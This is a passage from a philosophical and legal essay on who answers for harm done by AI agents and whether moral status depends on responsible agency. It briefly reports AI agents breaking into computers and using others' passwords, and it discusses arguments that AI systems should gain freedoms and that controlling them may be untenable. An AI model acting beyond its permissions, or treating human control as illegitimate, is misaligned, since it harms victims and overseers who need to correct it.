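| Deployment | Permissions, safeguards and intended use | The vendor gave the agent access to the firm's whole mailbox |
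| Use | Instructions to the system | A clerk told it to get an answer |
| Care after deployment | Monitoring and repair | The vendor ignored two reports of similar break-ins |

At each layer of this chain, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility under the ordinary legal rules. He does not think that everyone in the chain is liable. In the example, the vendor is the most responsible because it knew about the problem and could have restricted the agent's access. The clerk gave an ordinary instruction and had no reason to expect a break-in.

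Hilbert recognises that all this may be hard to prove. Several companies may have shaped the same system, the evidence may be hard to find inside it, and someone may have modified it after its release. Lawsuits are also slow. He points to Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, as a model for harm that can't be divided among those responsible. Under that law, one polluter can be made to pay for the whole cleanup. He also suggests that when foreseeable harm occurs, a company should have to show that it took adequate care. This presumption would protect the victim when evidence is missing, unlike the English presumption about children aged seven to thirteen, which protected the defendant.

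The word "autonomous" makes these human choices easy to overlook. According to an article on AIhub, a website about AI research, Kantian moral philosophers use the word for a rational agent's capacity to act on principles it has endorsed on reflection, which no current AI system has. The article adds that a company that blames a failure on its system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the permissions and training that people gave the system.

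Hilbert's reply works well for known kinds of failure, but not for a failure that nobody had reason to expect. There is also a risk of blaming the wrong person. *The Decision No One Authored* distinguishes tracing an outcome to somebody from showing that this person is answerable for it. Suppose the trucking firm had made its clerk approve each of the hundreds of steps the agent took every day, and she had clicked "yes" without being able to judge them. It would be easy to trace the outcome to her, but blaming her would be close to scapegoating.

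Strict liability could still get the shop its $100,000 in both cases, because it does not depend on fault. So the law can make someone pay even where Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame. That is probably enough for the furniture shop, but it would not satisfy Sparrow. The families of the soldiers in his example might reasonably want someone to answer for the deaths, in addition to receiving compensation.

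### Electronic persons and the laws against them

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for robots under which the most sophisticated ones could eventually become "electronic persons" and have to make good any damage they caused.

More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. In a resolution of October 2020, the Parliament itself considered it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that did not include electronic persons, and it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU did extend product liability to software, in a directive that member states must put into national law by December 2026.

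Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. An Idaho statute of 2022 denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. Both laws also cover parts of nature, so legislators were presumably thinking of the New Zealand river that has legal personhood as well as of AI.

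*Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist's essay in Truthdig, gives an argument for laws against AI personhood. If an AI agent were a person, the people behind it could blame it for what happened, which the essay calls "responsibility laundering". A law against AI personhood rules out one version of that excuse but does not decide which human or company has to pay, though California's statute comes closer to doing so.

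These bans may also be easier to get round than they look. Chesterman describes how the legal scholar Shawn Bayern suggested that a person could set up a limited liability company, add an AI system as a member and then resign. The company would be an ordinary legal person with no human members. Chesterman thinks this requires a somewhat tortured reading of the law. More simply, a human owner can stay in charge and put the agent into a company with hardly any money.

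### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may not give a clear answer when these agents break into computers. On 1 October 2026, after several AI companies had admitted to such break-ins, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

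MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill aimed at the people and companies behind the agents, despite the headline. An operator would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

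Hawley thinks of AI agents as products. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that at a hearing the day before the announcement, he objected to companies that say their products may be out of control but do not accept responsibility for the harm.

The word "recklessly" could cause trouble. In criminal law, a reckless person is usually one who is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway. If the recklessness has to be the agent's, a court would need to decide whether software can be aware of a risk, and a bill based on product liability ought to avoid that question. Hawley has spoken of users who *deploy* agents recklessly. On that reading, the court would look at what the trucking firm knew, and the firm would probably escape liability if it did not know that the agent might use someone else's password.

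The rule for developers is stricter, because "had reason to know" covers a developer that never thought about hacking but should have. Courts routinely award damages on that basis, but it is a more doubtful basis for imprisonment, which Murphy says the heads of AI companies could face. If a prison sentence expresses blame, the executive's own state of mind should matter, for the same reason it mattered whether a boy understood what he was doing.

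Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators have introduced the bill, while Dickinson Wright says only that they announced it. On 9 November, the firm was still writing about what would happen if the bill passed.

Other proposals focus on civil claims. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems in general. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would let attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft in October 2026 that would also make it easier to sue developers. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has a name easily confused with that of the Hawley–Murphy bill, but its full title refers to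 access and nondiscriminatory transfer (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider has rewritten its commercial terms so that business customers are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term could stop the trucking firm from recovering its losses from the provider, but it would not stop the furniture shop from suing the provider, because the shop never agreed to it.

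### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to sort AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person or organisation answers for them. The proposal is modelled on the treatment of animals in medieval England. By their account, the law controlled dangerous dogs through their owners, while people tolerated foxes and killed wolves, which were dangerous and had no owner.

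| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: a free language model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners would pay for the harm their Pomeranians and pit bulls do, and pit bulls would need closer regulation. The scholars want rules that keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also suggests that high-risk agents carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owners and list what the agents have permission to do.

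The advantage of this scheme is that a regulator can use it without knowing anything about an AI system's mind. But unlike an animal's species, whether somebody answers for a system can change. A system classed as a wolf becomes a pit bull if it is given a tag that identifies its owner. Harvard Magazine gives the July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but the agents belonged to OpenAI, as the company has acknowledged. By the scholars' own test, they look more like pit bulls that escaped their owner's control.

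### A harm of 100 and assets of 5

Weinstock suggests liability similar to a corporation's for agents that cannot be traced to anyone. The danger is that people whose agents can be traced to them would want the same treatment. Chesterman warned in 2020 that companies would have an incentive to move their risks onto electronic persons.

To see how strong the incentive is, suppose the furniture shop has lost $100,000. If the trucking firm runs the agent itself, it owes the shop the full $100,000. If the agent belongs to a separate legal entity with assets of $5,000, and the firm is not liable for what the entity does, the shop collects $5,000 and bears the other $95,000.

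The entity also changes how careful the firm is. Suppose the chance of such an accident is 10 per cent a year, and a safeguard costing 4 a year would reduce it to 2 per cent. The safeguard is worth buying because it reduces the expected harm from 10 to 2 a year.

| Who is liable | Firm's expected cost without the safeguard | Firm's expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, for all 100 | 10% × 100 = 10 | 4 + 2% × 100 = 6 |
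| The entity, up to 5 | 10% × 5 = 0.5 | 4 + 2% × 5 = 4.1 |

Buying the safeguard saves a firm 4 a year if the firm is liable for everything, but a firm that can lose only 5 would spend 3.6 more than it saves, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

Ordinary companies create the same temptation, but Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities would make it much worse. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) reproduces his abstract. His first reason is that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create. Suppose the firm runs twenty agents. If one company with assets of 100 owns all of them, it can pay the shop in full. If the firm creates twenty entities with assets of 5 each, it has still put up 100 in total, but the shop can recover only 5. Requiring each entity to hold a minimum amount of capital does not help much if the firm can divide its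 business into as many entities as it likes.

Many entities would also run on the same model. If a defect in that model makes all twenty agents do damage of 100 each in the same week, the total harm is 2,000. Even if the victims can reach the assets of all twenty entities, 1,900 remains unpaid. Insurance works best when accidents happen independently, as most house fires do, but these accidents would share a cause.

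Zucca therefore thinks that the model's developer should bear nearly all of the loss that the entities cannot pay. He compares this with the rule that a lender who bundles loans and sells them to investors must keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. In the example, 5 per cent of the unpaid loss is only 95.

He also criticises capital rules like those for insurers, which must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If a shared failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, such a rule may not account for it. A developer that reduced the chance to 1 in 2,000 would then get no credit.

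Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could work if the law added together the liability of entities under common control, made developers liable for defects in their models and required them to hold capital to cover that liability, and judged capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency.

The case for legal personhood is strongest when nobody can find the agent's owner. Suppose someone released the agent anonymously, and it has since earned 5 by selling its services. If the agent is a legal person, the shop can at least sue it and collect the 5. An industry-funded insurance pool, which Weinstock also proposes, could pay the rest.

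Personhood might even help when an agent has an owner. The shop would have one obvious defendant and would not have to work out which of Hilbert's five layers was at fault. If the law made the entity insure itself for 100, the shop would get all its money, and the insurer could then try to recover it from the developer. If the owner went bankrupt, his other creditors also could not reach the entity's own assets.

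But this argument depends mostly on the insurance, and many countries make drivers insure their cars without making the cars legal persons. Chesterman makes a similar point about paying victims from a central fund, which he says would make the AI system's legal personality a mere formality. Even reaching the anonymous agent's earnings does not clearly require personhood, because courts have long let people with certain claims proceed against a ship itself, and have sold the ship to pay them, without treating it as a holder of rights. An agent that has avoided being traced is also unlikely to register with the authorities and buy insurance.

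Legal personhood therefore seems useful mainly for unusual agents that have money and a known identity but no owner. For agents with owners, it adds little to what compulsory insurance would provide, and it would protect the owners from liability in a way the law would then have to limit. Owners could still get this protection if the law refused agents personhood, because an ordinary company with assets of 5 protects its owner in the same way. Zucca's conditions would be worth considering for those companies too.

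### What a finding of liability establishes

A court can hold a tiger's owner liable by finding that he kept the tiger and that it hurt somebody. Morrisons was liable because an employee had committed an assault in the course of his job. If a legislature made AI agents legal persons, a court could hold one strictly liable for causing a certain kind of harm, and the victim could collect from its assets. The court would not have to ask whether the agent could give a reason for what it did or whether it deserved blame.

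A criminal conviction usually also requires the prosecution to prove a state of mind. When a court convicts a company, it typically finds that state of mind in the people who run it, which leaves open whether the company itself is to blame. Chesterman sees no great legal obstacle to prosecuting an AI system if it had legal personality like a company's. A court could fine it, revoke its licence or order its destruction. But officials also have vicious dogs put down without deciding that the dogs are guilty. A fine deters a company because its managers respond to losing money, and it would deter an AI system only if the system were programmed to give money similar importance.

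Something can also be a responsible agent even if the law does not treat it as a person. Under Roman law, an owner whose slave had damaged a neighbour's property could either pay for the damage or hand over the slave, and a similar rule applied to animals. Yet the slave could have explained and regretted what he did as well as any citizen. Similarly, the Idaho statute settles whether an AI system can be a legal person in Idaho, not whether any AI system can fairly be blamed.

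## Does moral status depend on being a responsible agent?

Roman law let an owner hand over a slave who had caused harm, just as he could hand over an ox. This wronged the slave, and a natural explanation is that the slave, unlike the ox, could answer for what he had done. If that is why he mattered morally, moral status may depend on being a responsible agent.

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake. Someone who burns a cat wrongs the cat, even if they own it, in a way that no one can wrong a car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the highest degree, full moral status, as mainly a very strong protection against being killed, hurt or used in experiments, even to save several others. Nearly everyone grants this protection to healthy adults. Most people also grant it to babies and to adults with severe cognitive disabilities,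 but philosophers have found it hard to say what all these people have in common that most animals lack.

### From responsibility to status

The argument for making status depend on responsibility is short:

1. Only persons have full moral status.
2. A being is a person only if others can fairly hold it responsible.
3. So a being has full moral status only if others can fairly hold it responsible.

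"Person" can mean either a being that matters morally or a being that can do right and wrong, and this ambiguity makes it seem more plausible than it should that moral status depends on being a responsible agent. Specialists also differ in how they use terms for moral status. *Animal Cognition and Moral Status* (2022), for example, reserves "moral patient" for beings that cannot deliberate morally, which would exclude a typical adult, even one who has been mugged.

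Immanuel Kant gave the argument its most influential basis. In the *Groundwork*, he divided beings into things, which have only relative value as means, and persons, whose rational nature makes them ends in themselves. His later *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals* defines a person as someone to whom actions can be imputed, which is close to defining a person as a responsible agent.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard has reconstructed Kant's reasoning. Suppose a woman decides to learn the cello. Kant thought that the things we want have only conditional worth, so the lessons are worth pursuing only because she has rationally chosen them. In choosing them, she therefore treats her capacity for rational choice as the source of their worth, and must value that capacity more than the lessons. Since that capacity is no more valuable in her than in anyone else, she must respect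 it in everyone.

This would explain why people are equal. A banker and a cleaner both govern themselves by reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* confirms that Kant considered this decisive grounds for equal respect. But even if the reasoning works, it shows only that rational agents matter, not that nobody else does. The cellist also minds a toothache because it hurts, not because she has rationally chosen to avoid it. By the same kind of reasoning, she should conclude that pain matters in anyone who can feel it.

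Contractualists start from the rules that people can justify to one another. Suppose two farmers share a stream, and each agrees not to drain it if the other does the same. Each can demand restraint from the other and can be blamed for breaking the agreement. A being that could not understand the rule could not make that demand or be blamed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* calls this requirement symmetry, meaning that a being can make moral claims on others only if others can make moral claims on it.

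Some versions of contractualism base moral status on the capacity for relationships of mutual respect rather than on bargaining power, so a man whom everyone has abandoned on a desert island keeps his full status. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and a poor man can reasonably reject a principle that suits his rich neighbour.

Even so, the rules can also protect those who don't make them. The farmers could agree to keep poison out of the stream because a baby drinks from it. Some contractualists reply that parents could reasonably refuse any agreement that left their children unprotected, but this may protect the baby only for her parents' sake.

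### Babies, profoundly disabled adults and cats

A three-month-old baby is not responsible for anything she does. If only responsible agents have full moral status, killing her does not wrong her in the way killing an adult does.

A defender of the argument can still give reasons not to kill a baby. Killing her would devastate her parents, or deprive another couple of the chance to adopt her. A society that was careless with babies might raise callous adults. These are good reasons, but none of them is for the baby's own sake, and not all of them would apply to an orphan whom nobody wanted and whose death nobody discovered. Most people think that killing the orphan would wrong the orphan, and it is hard to believe that they are mistaken.

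The same difficulty arises for adults with what the encyclopedia calls radical cognitive disabilities, which prevent someone from developing abilities such as self-awareness or the capacity to respond to moral demands. The category is deliberately narrow and excludes people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities, who have these abilities. Eva Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter has a profound cognitive disability, doubts that we should assume anybody lacks them altogether. Jeff McMahan, who works on the ethics of killing, thinks that some people probably do, because the brain develops gradually before and after birth and its development can stop at any point. It is very difficult to tell whether a particular person belongs in the category, since tests can miss abilities that someone cannot express in words, but the argument from responsibility has a problem if even one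 such person could exist.

Many people think animals have some moral status but not full status. Kant thought they had none, and that cruelty to animals was wrong because it could make us cruel to people. On this view, a dying man who tortures his cat, and who will never see another person, does nothing wrong to the cat and perhaps nothing wrong at all. A defender of the argument can avoid this conclusion by making responsibility necessary only for full status, but then the baby, like the cat, would lack full status.

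### Singer and Regan on marginal cases

The argument from marginal cases uses the comparison between babies and animals to argue for better treatment of animals. (Many people dislike the name, since it treats disabled people as marginal.) It goes roughly like this:

1. If all conscious human beings are protected by some feature of their own minds, they must all have that feature.
2. Some of them are not rational or responsible, so the feature is not rationality or responsibility.
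3. Less demanding features that they do all have, such as the ability to suffer, are also found in many animals.
4. So, unless there is another relevant difference, those animals deserve the same protection.

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer uses the argument to defend equal consideration of interests, the view that a pain counts equally whether a child or a pig feels it. In *Animal Liberation* he asks whether a scientist who experiments on animals would be willing to use an orphaned human baby with severe brain damage instead. If the animal is at least as aware and as sensitive to pain as the baby, Singer thinks a scientist who refuses is simply favouring his own species.

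Equal consideration allows for different treatment. Killing a woman who has plans for the next thirty years may frustrate far more interests than killing a bird, so Singer can say it is much worse. But as a utilitarian, he would in principle allow a harmful experiment on an animal or a human if it did enough good.

In *The Case for Animal Rights*, the American philosopher Tom Regan argues that a being's value does not depend on moral agency, because we wrong babies directly when we hurt them, although they are not moral agents. He suggests that value depends instead on being the "subject of a life", which roughly means having desires, memories and a welfare of one's own. In his view, all who meet this condition have equal value, and none of them may be used merely for the benefit of others. Regan thought that most mammals meet it after their first year.

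The argument could also be used to justify treating some human beings as badly as we treat animals. McMahan wants us to treat animals and people with comparable minds more alike, mostly by treating animals better. But he doesn't think we can extend the full traditional standard for human beings to animals. Some babies are born without the higher brain and are never conscious. He argues that if it were seriously wrong to kill them, consistency would require us to say the same of killing an animal that could never be conscious, which he finds unacceptable.

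Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas reply that we are more certain that all human beings are equal, and rank above animals, than we are of any argument to the contrary. If so, the four steps must contain a mistake, even if we can't find it. This may be a reasonable reply to Singer and Regan, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to base moral status on responsibility, because our certainty that babies matter is the strongest evidence against that view.

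### Could potential or species membership explain it?

Perhaps a baby has full moral status because she will *become* a responsible agent, but Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no authority over the army. Similarly, a small child is not yet entitled to own a house or manage her money, though one day she will be.

Potential makes some difference to how we should treat children. Schools give extra lessons to children who might become great musicians, and we would wrong a girl if we did nothing to prepare her to vote. But these are reasons to develop an ability, not evidence that she already has the claims that will come with it. Basing moral status on potential would also protect the wrong group. A baby with a fatal illness who will die at six months will never be responsible for anything, but doctors still must not use her in a dangerous experiment. An early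 embryo usually does have the potential to become responsible, yet many people who would protect the baby don't think the embryo has full moral status.

Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Surovell suggest that someone has moral status if they *could have had* the abilities of a typical human being. This includes a dying baby and an adult with a radical disability, who were unlucky, but not a cat, which could never have reasoned like a person. David DeGrazia asks why bad luck should confer moral status, as if to compensate for it. His question seems hard to answer, because bad luck may be a reason to help someone, but only if they already have moral status.

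Basing moral status on membership in a normally rational species would also protect every human being. McMahan objects by imagining that scientists make some chimpanzees as intelligent as people. If these Superchimps came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, rationality would become normal for the species, and the ordinary chimpanzees would gain full status although nothing about them had changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the Superchimps became a separate species, a disabled Superchimp would, oddly, have a higher status than an ordinary chimpanzee with the same abilities.

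Philosophers such as Cora Diamond and Stephen Mulhall would say that this story treats "human being" as a term from biology. On their view, we learn what a human being is by learning how to treat one, such as by giving people names and not eating them even when they are dead. Someone who sees a disabled man as a human being already sees him as a fellow creature, and doesn't need a further argument about his abilities. This seems to describe how most people think, but it works less well as a justification, because communities have often counted too few others as fellow creatures. Diamond's side can reply that racists contradict the rest of their own moral practice, but that works only where the rest is good enough.

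### Kittay, McMahan and Scanlon's trustees

Kittay bases moral status on relationships instead. On her account, being some mother's child is enough. A man who will never speak or make a plan is still somebody's son, and people who treat him as less than a person fail to recognise the care his mother has given him.

McMahan answers that a relationship gives special reasons only to the people in it. A mother has a reason to protect her son that a stranger lacks, and the stranger may only have to respect the mother's duty to him. The son would then be badly protected if his family died or abandoned him. Moral status is supposed to give everyone a reason to protect him, including an intelligent Martian with no relatives on Earth.

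McMahan seems right that a relationship alone cannot explain why strangers must not harm the man. A supporter of Kittay could reply that an orphan is still some mother's child, and that the Martian ought to care about that. But a calf is also some mother's child, and if the supporter replies that only human mothers count, the Superchimp objection applies again.

Kittay has a stronger case about who can judge what he is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relatives and professionals often come to recognise the moods and wishes of people who at first seemed unresponsive, after spending a long time with them. Treating such people as members of the community can also help them to develop. The encyclopedia suggests presuming that every human being has full status, perhaps without allowing anyone to disprove it, because mistakes are likely and their consequences terrible.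 It concedes that this is a somewhat grudging basis for equality, since perfect tests would remove much of the need for the presumption.

Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum try to base moral status on both relationships and abilities. A beginner who slowly picks out a scale on the piano is doing an incomplete version of playing. Similarly, they argue, a baby who takes turns smiling with her father is doing an incomplete version of following a rule. She can do this only because he is bringing her up to do more, but the ability is hers. A dog that takes turns with its owner is not learning to reason, so its turn-taking doesn't count as an incomplete version of following a rule.

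This fits Strawson's picture of a father who half trains and half blames his four-year-old, and it explains how a child who is not yet responsible can already share in what responsible people do. But it excludes anyone who cannot imitate such activities at all. Jaworska and Tannenbaum claim only that the ability raises the baby's status above the dog's, not that it gives the baby full moral status.

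Contractualists have difficulty with people who cannot understand justifications, because nobody can justify anything *to* them. Scanlon proposes that a trustee could represent such a person by asking what he would reasonably reject if he understood the question. Suppose a hospital wants to give a man like this a painful experimental drug, and the test will benefit only other patients. His trustee can object that the man has the same reason as anyone else to avoid pain.

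Trusteeship works well as a method of representation, and courts already appoint guardians to do something similar. But a trustee could make the same objection on behalf of a monkey, and Scanlon leaves open whether one should. To exclude the monkey, he needs a prior reason for giving the man a trustee. He finds one in the "tie of birth" between human beings, but that answer faces McMahan's Martian objection. The trustee's objection also depends on the man's ability to suffer, which a rock lacks, and not on his ability to answer for his actions.

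### Six reasons to distrust the test

Responsibility would be a poor test of moral status even if one of these replies succeeded. One reason is that the word has several senses, as Hart's example of the sea captain shows. The argument from responsibility needs the capacity sense throughout, but people who use the argument can easily end up asking instead whether someone can be prosecuted.

Legislators can also change who counts as a responsible agent in the legal sense, but this does not change anyone's moral status. Hurting a fourteen-year-old did not become any worse when Sweden lowered its age of criminal responsibility.

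These two problems come from using the test carelessly, and philosophers can avoid both by basing it on the capacity for responsibility. A third problem is harder to avoid, because this capacity comes in degrees, whereas most people think that basic moral status is equal. If an adult's capacity is 1 and a fifteen-year-old's is 0.6, and moral status were proportional to capacity, killing the fifteen-year-old would be only 60 per cent as bad as killing the adult. Careful, thoughtful adults would also have higher moral status than impulsive ones.

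The usual solution is a threshold. John Rawls compared it to a circle: a point just inside the edge is as much inside as the centre. With a threshold of 0.5, the two cousins have equal status, but two people at 0.49 and 0.51 do not, even though they are almost indistinguishable. Countries accept arbitrary lines of this kind for voting, where a mature seventeen-year-old only has to wait a year. Such a line is much harder to accept when it decides whom scientists may experiment on.

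People can also lose the capacity briefly. The man who burned down his neighbour's house was not responsible that night, but it would still have been wrong for the police to shoot him without good reason. The same is true of a woman in a feverish delirium. A defender may say that they still have the underlying capacity and the illness has only blocked it. That is plausible for someone asleep, but less plausible if a drug has removed the capacity and the brain must rebuild it. The defender then has to rely on what the patient used to be or will become, which raises all the difficulties of appealing to potential.

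The test may also wrongly include some things as well as wrongly exclude others. A company can explain its decisions, make promises and be sued for breaking them. If that makes it a responsible agent, and being one is enough for full moral status, then winding up a company is something like killing a person. A defender who replies that companies lack feelings, or a life of their own, is relying on something babies have rather than on responsibility.

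Finally, the people who apply the test may benefit from the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that societies have routinely denied the moral status of foreigners, racial minorities and women. A slave owner had a financial interest in deciding that his slaves could not reason or govern themselves. He could also keep them from learning to read and then cite their ignorance as evidence. This does not show that the test is false. But responsibility is harder to observe than a baby's pain and easier to deny, so it is especially dangerous to let interested parties judge it.

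### What responsibility does give people

A seven-year-old and her mother have an equal claim not to be killed. Doctors may give the girl a blood transfusion that she refuses, but they may not override her mother's refusal if the mother understands that she will die without one. The mother matters no more than her daughter, but she has the right to decide because she can weigh the reasons and act on her decision.

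The American philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished rights of respect, which come with having a will of one's own, from rights of humanity, which he thought human beings without such a will could also have. He described morality as a set of "independent spheres of authority to permit, forbid, and require". An adult can permit a surgeon to cut her, and without her permission the same cut is an assault. A baby cannot permit or forbid anything, so her parents decide for her, but they may not hurt her for fun.

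Quinn thought that having a will was enough for full status, and perhaps it is. But the claims that specifically need responsible agency are narrower:

| Claim | What it requires | Baby | Seven-year-old | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to be hurt for no good reason | Being able to suffer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To be reasoned with | Understanding reasons | No | Partly | Yes |
| To make binding promises | Understanding and keeping commitments | No | Partly | Yes |
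| To run one's own life | Judging and acting for oneself | No | In small matters | Yes |

Strawson's objective attitude, in which we manage people instead of arguing with them, is insulting to an adult who can argue back. A husband who hides his wife's car keys because he thinks she drives too much may do her no harm, but he treats her as if she could not be reasoned with.

Responsibility is a good test for these claims largely for the same reasons that it is a bad test for basic status. The claims can come in degrees, so a sixteen-year-old may choose his own treatment for a torn knee ligament before he may sign a mortgage. They can also lapse briefly. The delirious woman may lose her power to refuse an injection until her fever falls, but it is still wrong for the nurses to hurt her for fun. Legislators can reasonably adjust the ages at which children gain these powers, because children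 below those ages keep their protection from harm.

### Growing up and artificial agents

Some people who expect AI systems to develop complex goals of their own think these systems should eventually gain freedoms as children do. We let children grow up, take on adult freedoms and use them to become rich and powerful, and we would be horrified by parents who engineered a child to serve them and corrected any wishes of her own. If children are entitled to these freedoms because of the kind of mind they have, the argument goes, then an AI system with a similar mind should have the same freedoms, whatever it is made of.

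Even supporters of this argument accept that the comparison has practical limits. We have long experience of how children turn out, but none of how a new kind of AI system would use its freedom. Freedoms designed for people may also not work for software. An eighteen-year-old gets one vote, but if AI systems could vote, somebody could make a million copies of one the day before an election. Others object that developers can choose what to build, and should either avoid building anything that would have claims against them or build systems that want no rights. But even if the engineered child were perfectly content to serve, many people would still think her parents had wronged her, which suggests that wanting no rights is not enough.

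A girl who gets control of her life at eighteen has mattered morally since she was born, and growing up adds three claims to the one she already had. Showing that an AI system reasons as well as an adult would not show that it matters morally. If nothing can go well or badly for the system, it is unclear how freedom would benefit it. Supporters often reply that complex preferences are enough to make a being matter, even if it feels no pleasure or pain. That may be true, but it is a further premise about moral status, which the comparison with growing up does not support.

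*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) has a similar gap. Ward proposes three necessary conditions for personhood: agency, an understanding of other minds, and self-awareness, which includes the ability to reflect on one's own aims and change them. He warns that if AI systems are persons, seeking to control them may be ethically untenable. Whether it is would depend on which claims they had. Most people consider a seven-year-old a person, for example, and her parents control her bedtime, her diet and where she goes to school.

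*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that communities confer to solve practical problems, and denies that there is any hidden fact about which beings are persons. Communities can split up the bundle. They might give an ownerless AI agent duties, and assets that a court could seize, as courts can seize a ship, but no vote. They might protect another AI system because a family has come to regard it as something like an ancestor, much as New Zealand's law protects a river.

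This is an attractive account of *legal* persons, and splitting the bundle fits the table above. But Leibo and colleagues extend it to moral personhood. If a community confers moral status, it is hard to explain why a community was wrong to withhold it from slaves. A pragmatist can reply that a different arrangement would have worked better, but slavery worked well enough for the owners, and counting the slaves' suffering against it already assumes that the slaves matter.

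An AI system could have either responsibility or moral status without the other. One system might understand moral reasons, explain its decisions truthfully, keep its commitments and change its conduct when someone shows it a mistake, but have no experiences and no welfare. It might be fair to ask this system to answer for what it did, although switching it off would not wrong it. A much simpler system might be able to suffer as a mouse does but be unable to understand a rule. Tormenting it would be wrong, even though nobody could blame it for anything.

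| | Can be wronged | Cannot be wronged |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible agent | Healthy adult | The imagined system without experiences |
| Not a responsible agent | Baby, cat, the imagined system that suffers | Storm, parked car |

The idea of a responsible agent that cannot be wronged is controversial. A utilitarian like Singer would accept that such an agent is possible, because a system without experiences has no interests to harm. A Kantian would say that anything able to govern itself by moral reasons is an end in itself, so switching off such a system for our convenience could wrong it even if it felt nothing.

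## What must a usable definition of a responsible agent capture?

A usable definition of a responsible agent must settle whether others can fairly ask a particular agent to answer for a particular act. A being can matter morally without being responsible for anything, so the definition can leave open who matters morally. It should count healthy adults as responsible and newborn babies as not responsible, and it should specify what evidence to look for in cases where people disagree.

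### Four tests that are too simple

A definition should name the abilities that usually come with age. Age itself is the easiest thing to check, but an adult can lack those abilities, like the delusional forty-year-old who burned down a house.

A usable definition should not make intelligence the test of responsibility. A mathematician in a manic episode may still be able to prove theorems while seeing no objection to spending his family's savings on a shopping spree. A man with a mild intellectual disability may be unable to count his change but hand in a wallet because he knows its owner will miss it, and he is a better candidate for praise than the mathematician.

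Legal liability doesn't reliably show who is a responsible agent. When a couple's horses bolted onto a main road, the couple was held liable although no judge blamed them. Roman law treated a slave as property even though he could answer for what he did.

Saying sorry proves little about whether someone is a responsible agent. A three-year-old may say it only because her father won't let her leave the table until she does. An embezzler who never apologises is still a responsible agent, and most people would blame him more for not apologising. An apology is useful evidence mainly if the person then behaves differently.

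### List and Pettit's three conditions

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed a better starting point in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, which asks whether organisations can be agents. They gave three conditions for being fit to be held responsible, and *Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte, 2017) explains the first two in detail. First, the agent must face a normatively significant choice, one in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong. Second, it must be able to judge that choice by picking out what makes it a moral one and understanding that some outcomes matter more than others. Third, it must have the control it needs to choose between its options.

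Suppose a pharmacist receives a prescription for ten times the usual dose of a drug. Whether to fill it is a significant choice because the patient could die. She can judge the choice because she knows that the dose is dangerous and that a patient's life matters more than serving customers quickly. She has control because she can refuse to fill the prescription. If a forger had hidden the dose so well that no pharmacist could have spotted it, she would have lacked the information to judge the choice. If a robber had been pointing a gun at her, she would have lacked control.

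In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) restates the conditions as moral agency (the ability to judge right and wrong and respond appropriately), knowledge (having the relevant information, or reasonable access to it) and control. He assumes for the sake of argument that these are necessary and sufficient, perhaps after some refinement.

List thinks a well-organised company can meet these conditions. It may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, and outsiders can give reasons for challenging its conduct and get reasons in reply. Pettit calls such an organisation "conversable". List then extends the conditions to AI systems. He argues that agency does not depend on whether an agent consists of cells, electronics or people working together, so if companies can be responsible, AI systems could be too, in principle. He does not claim that any existing AI system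 is responsible.

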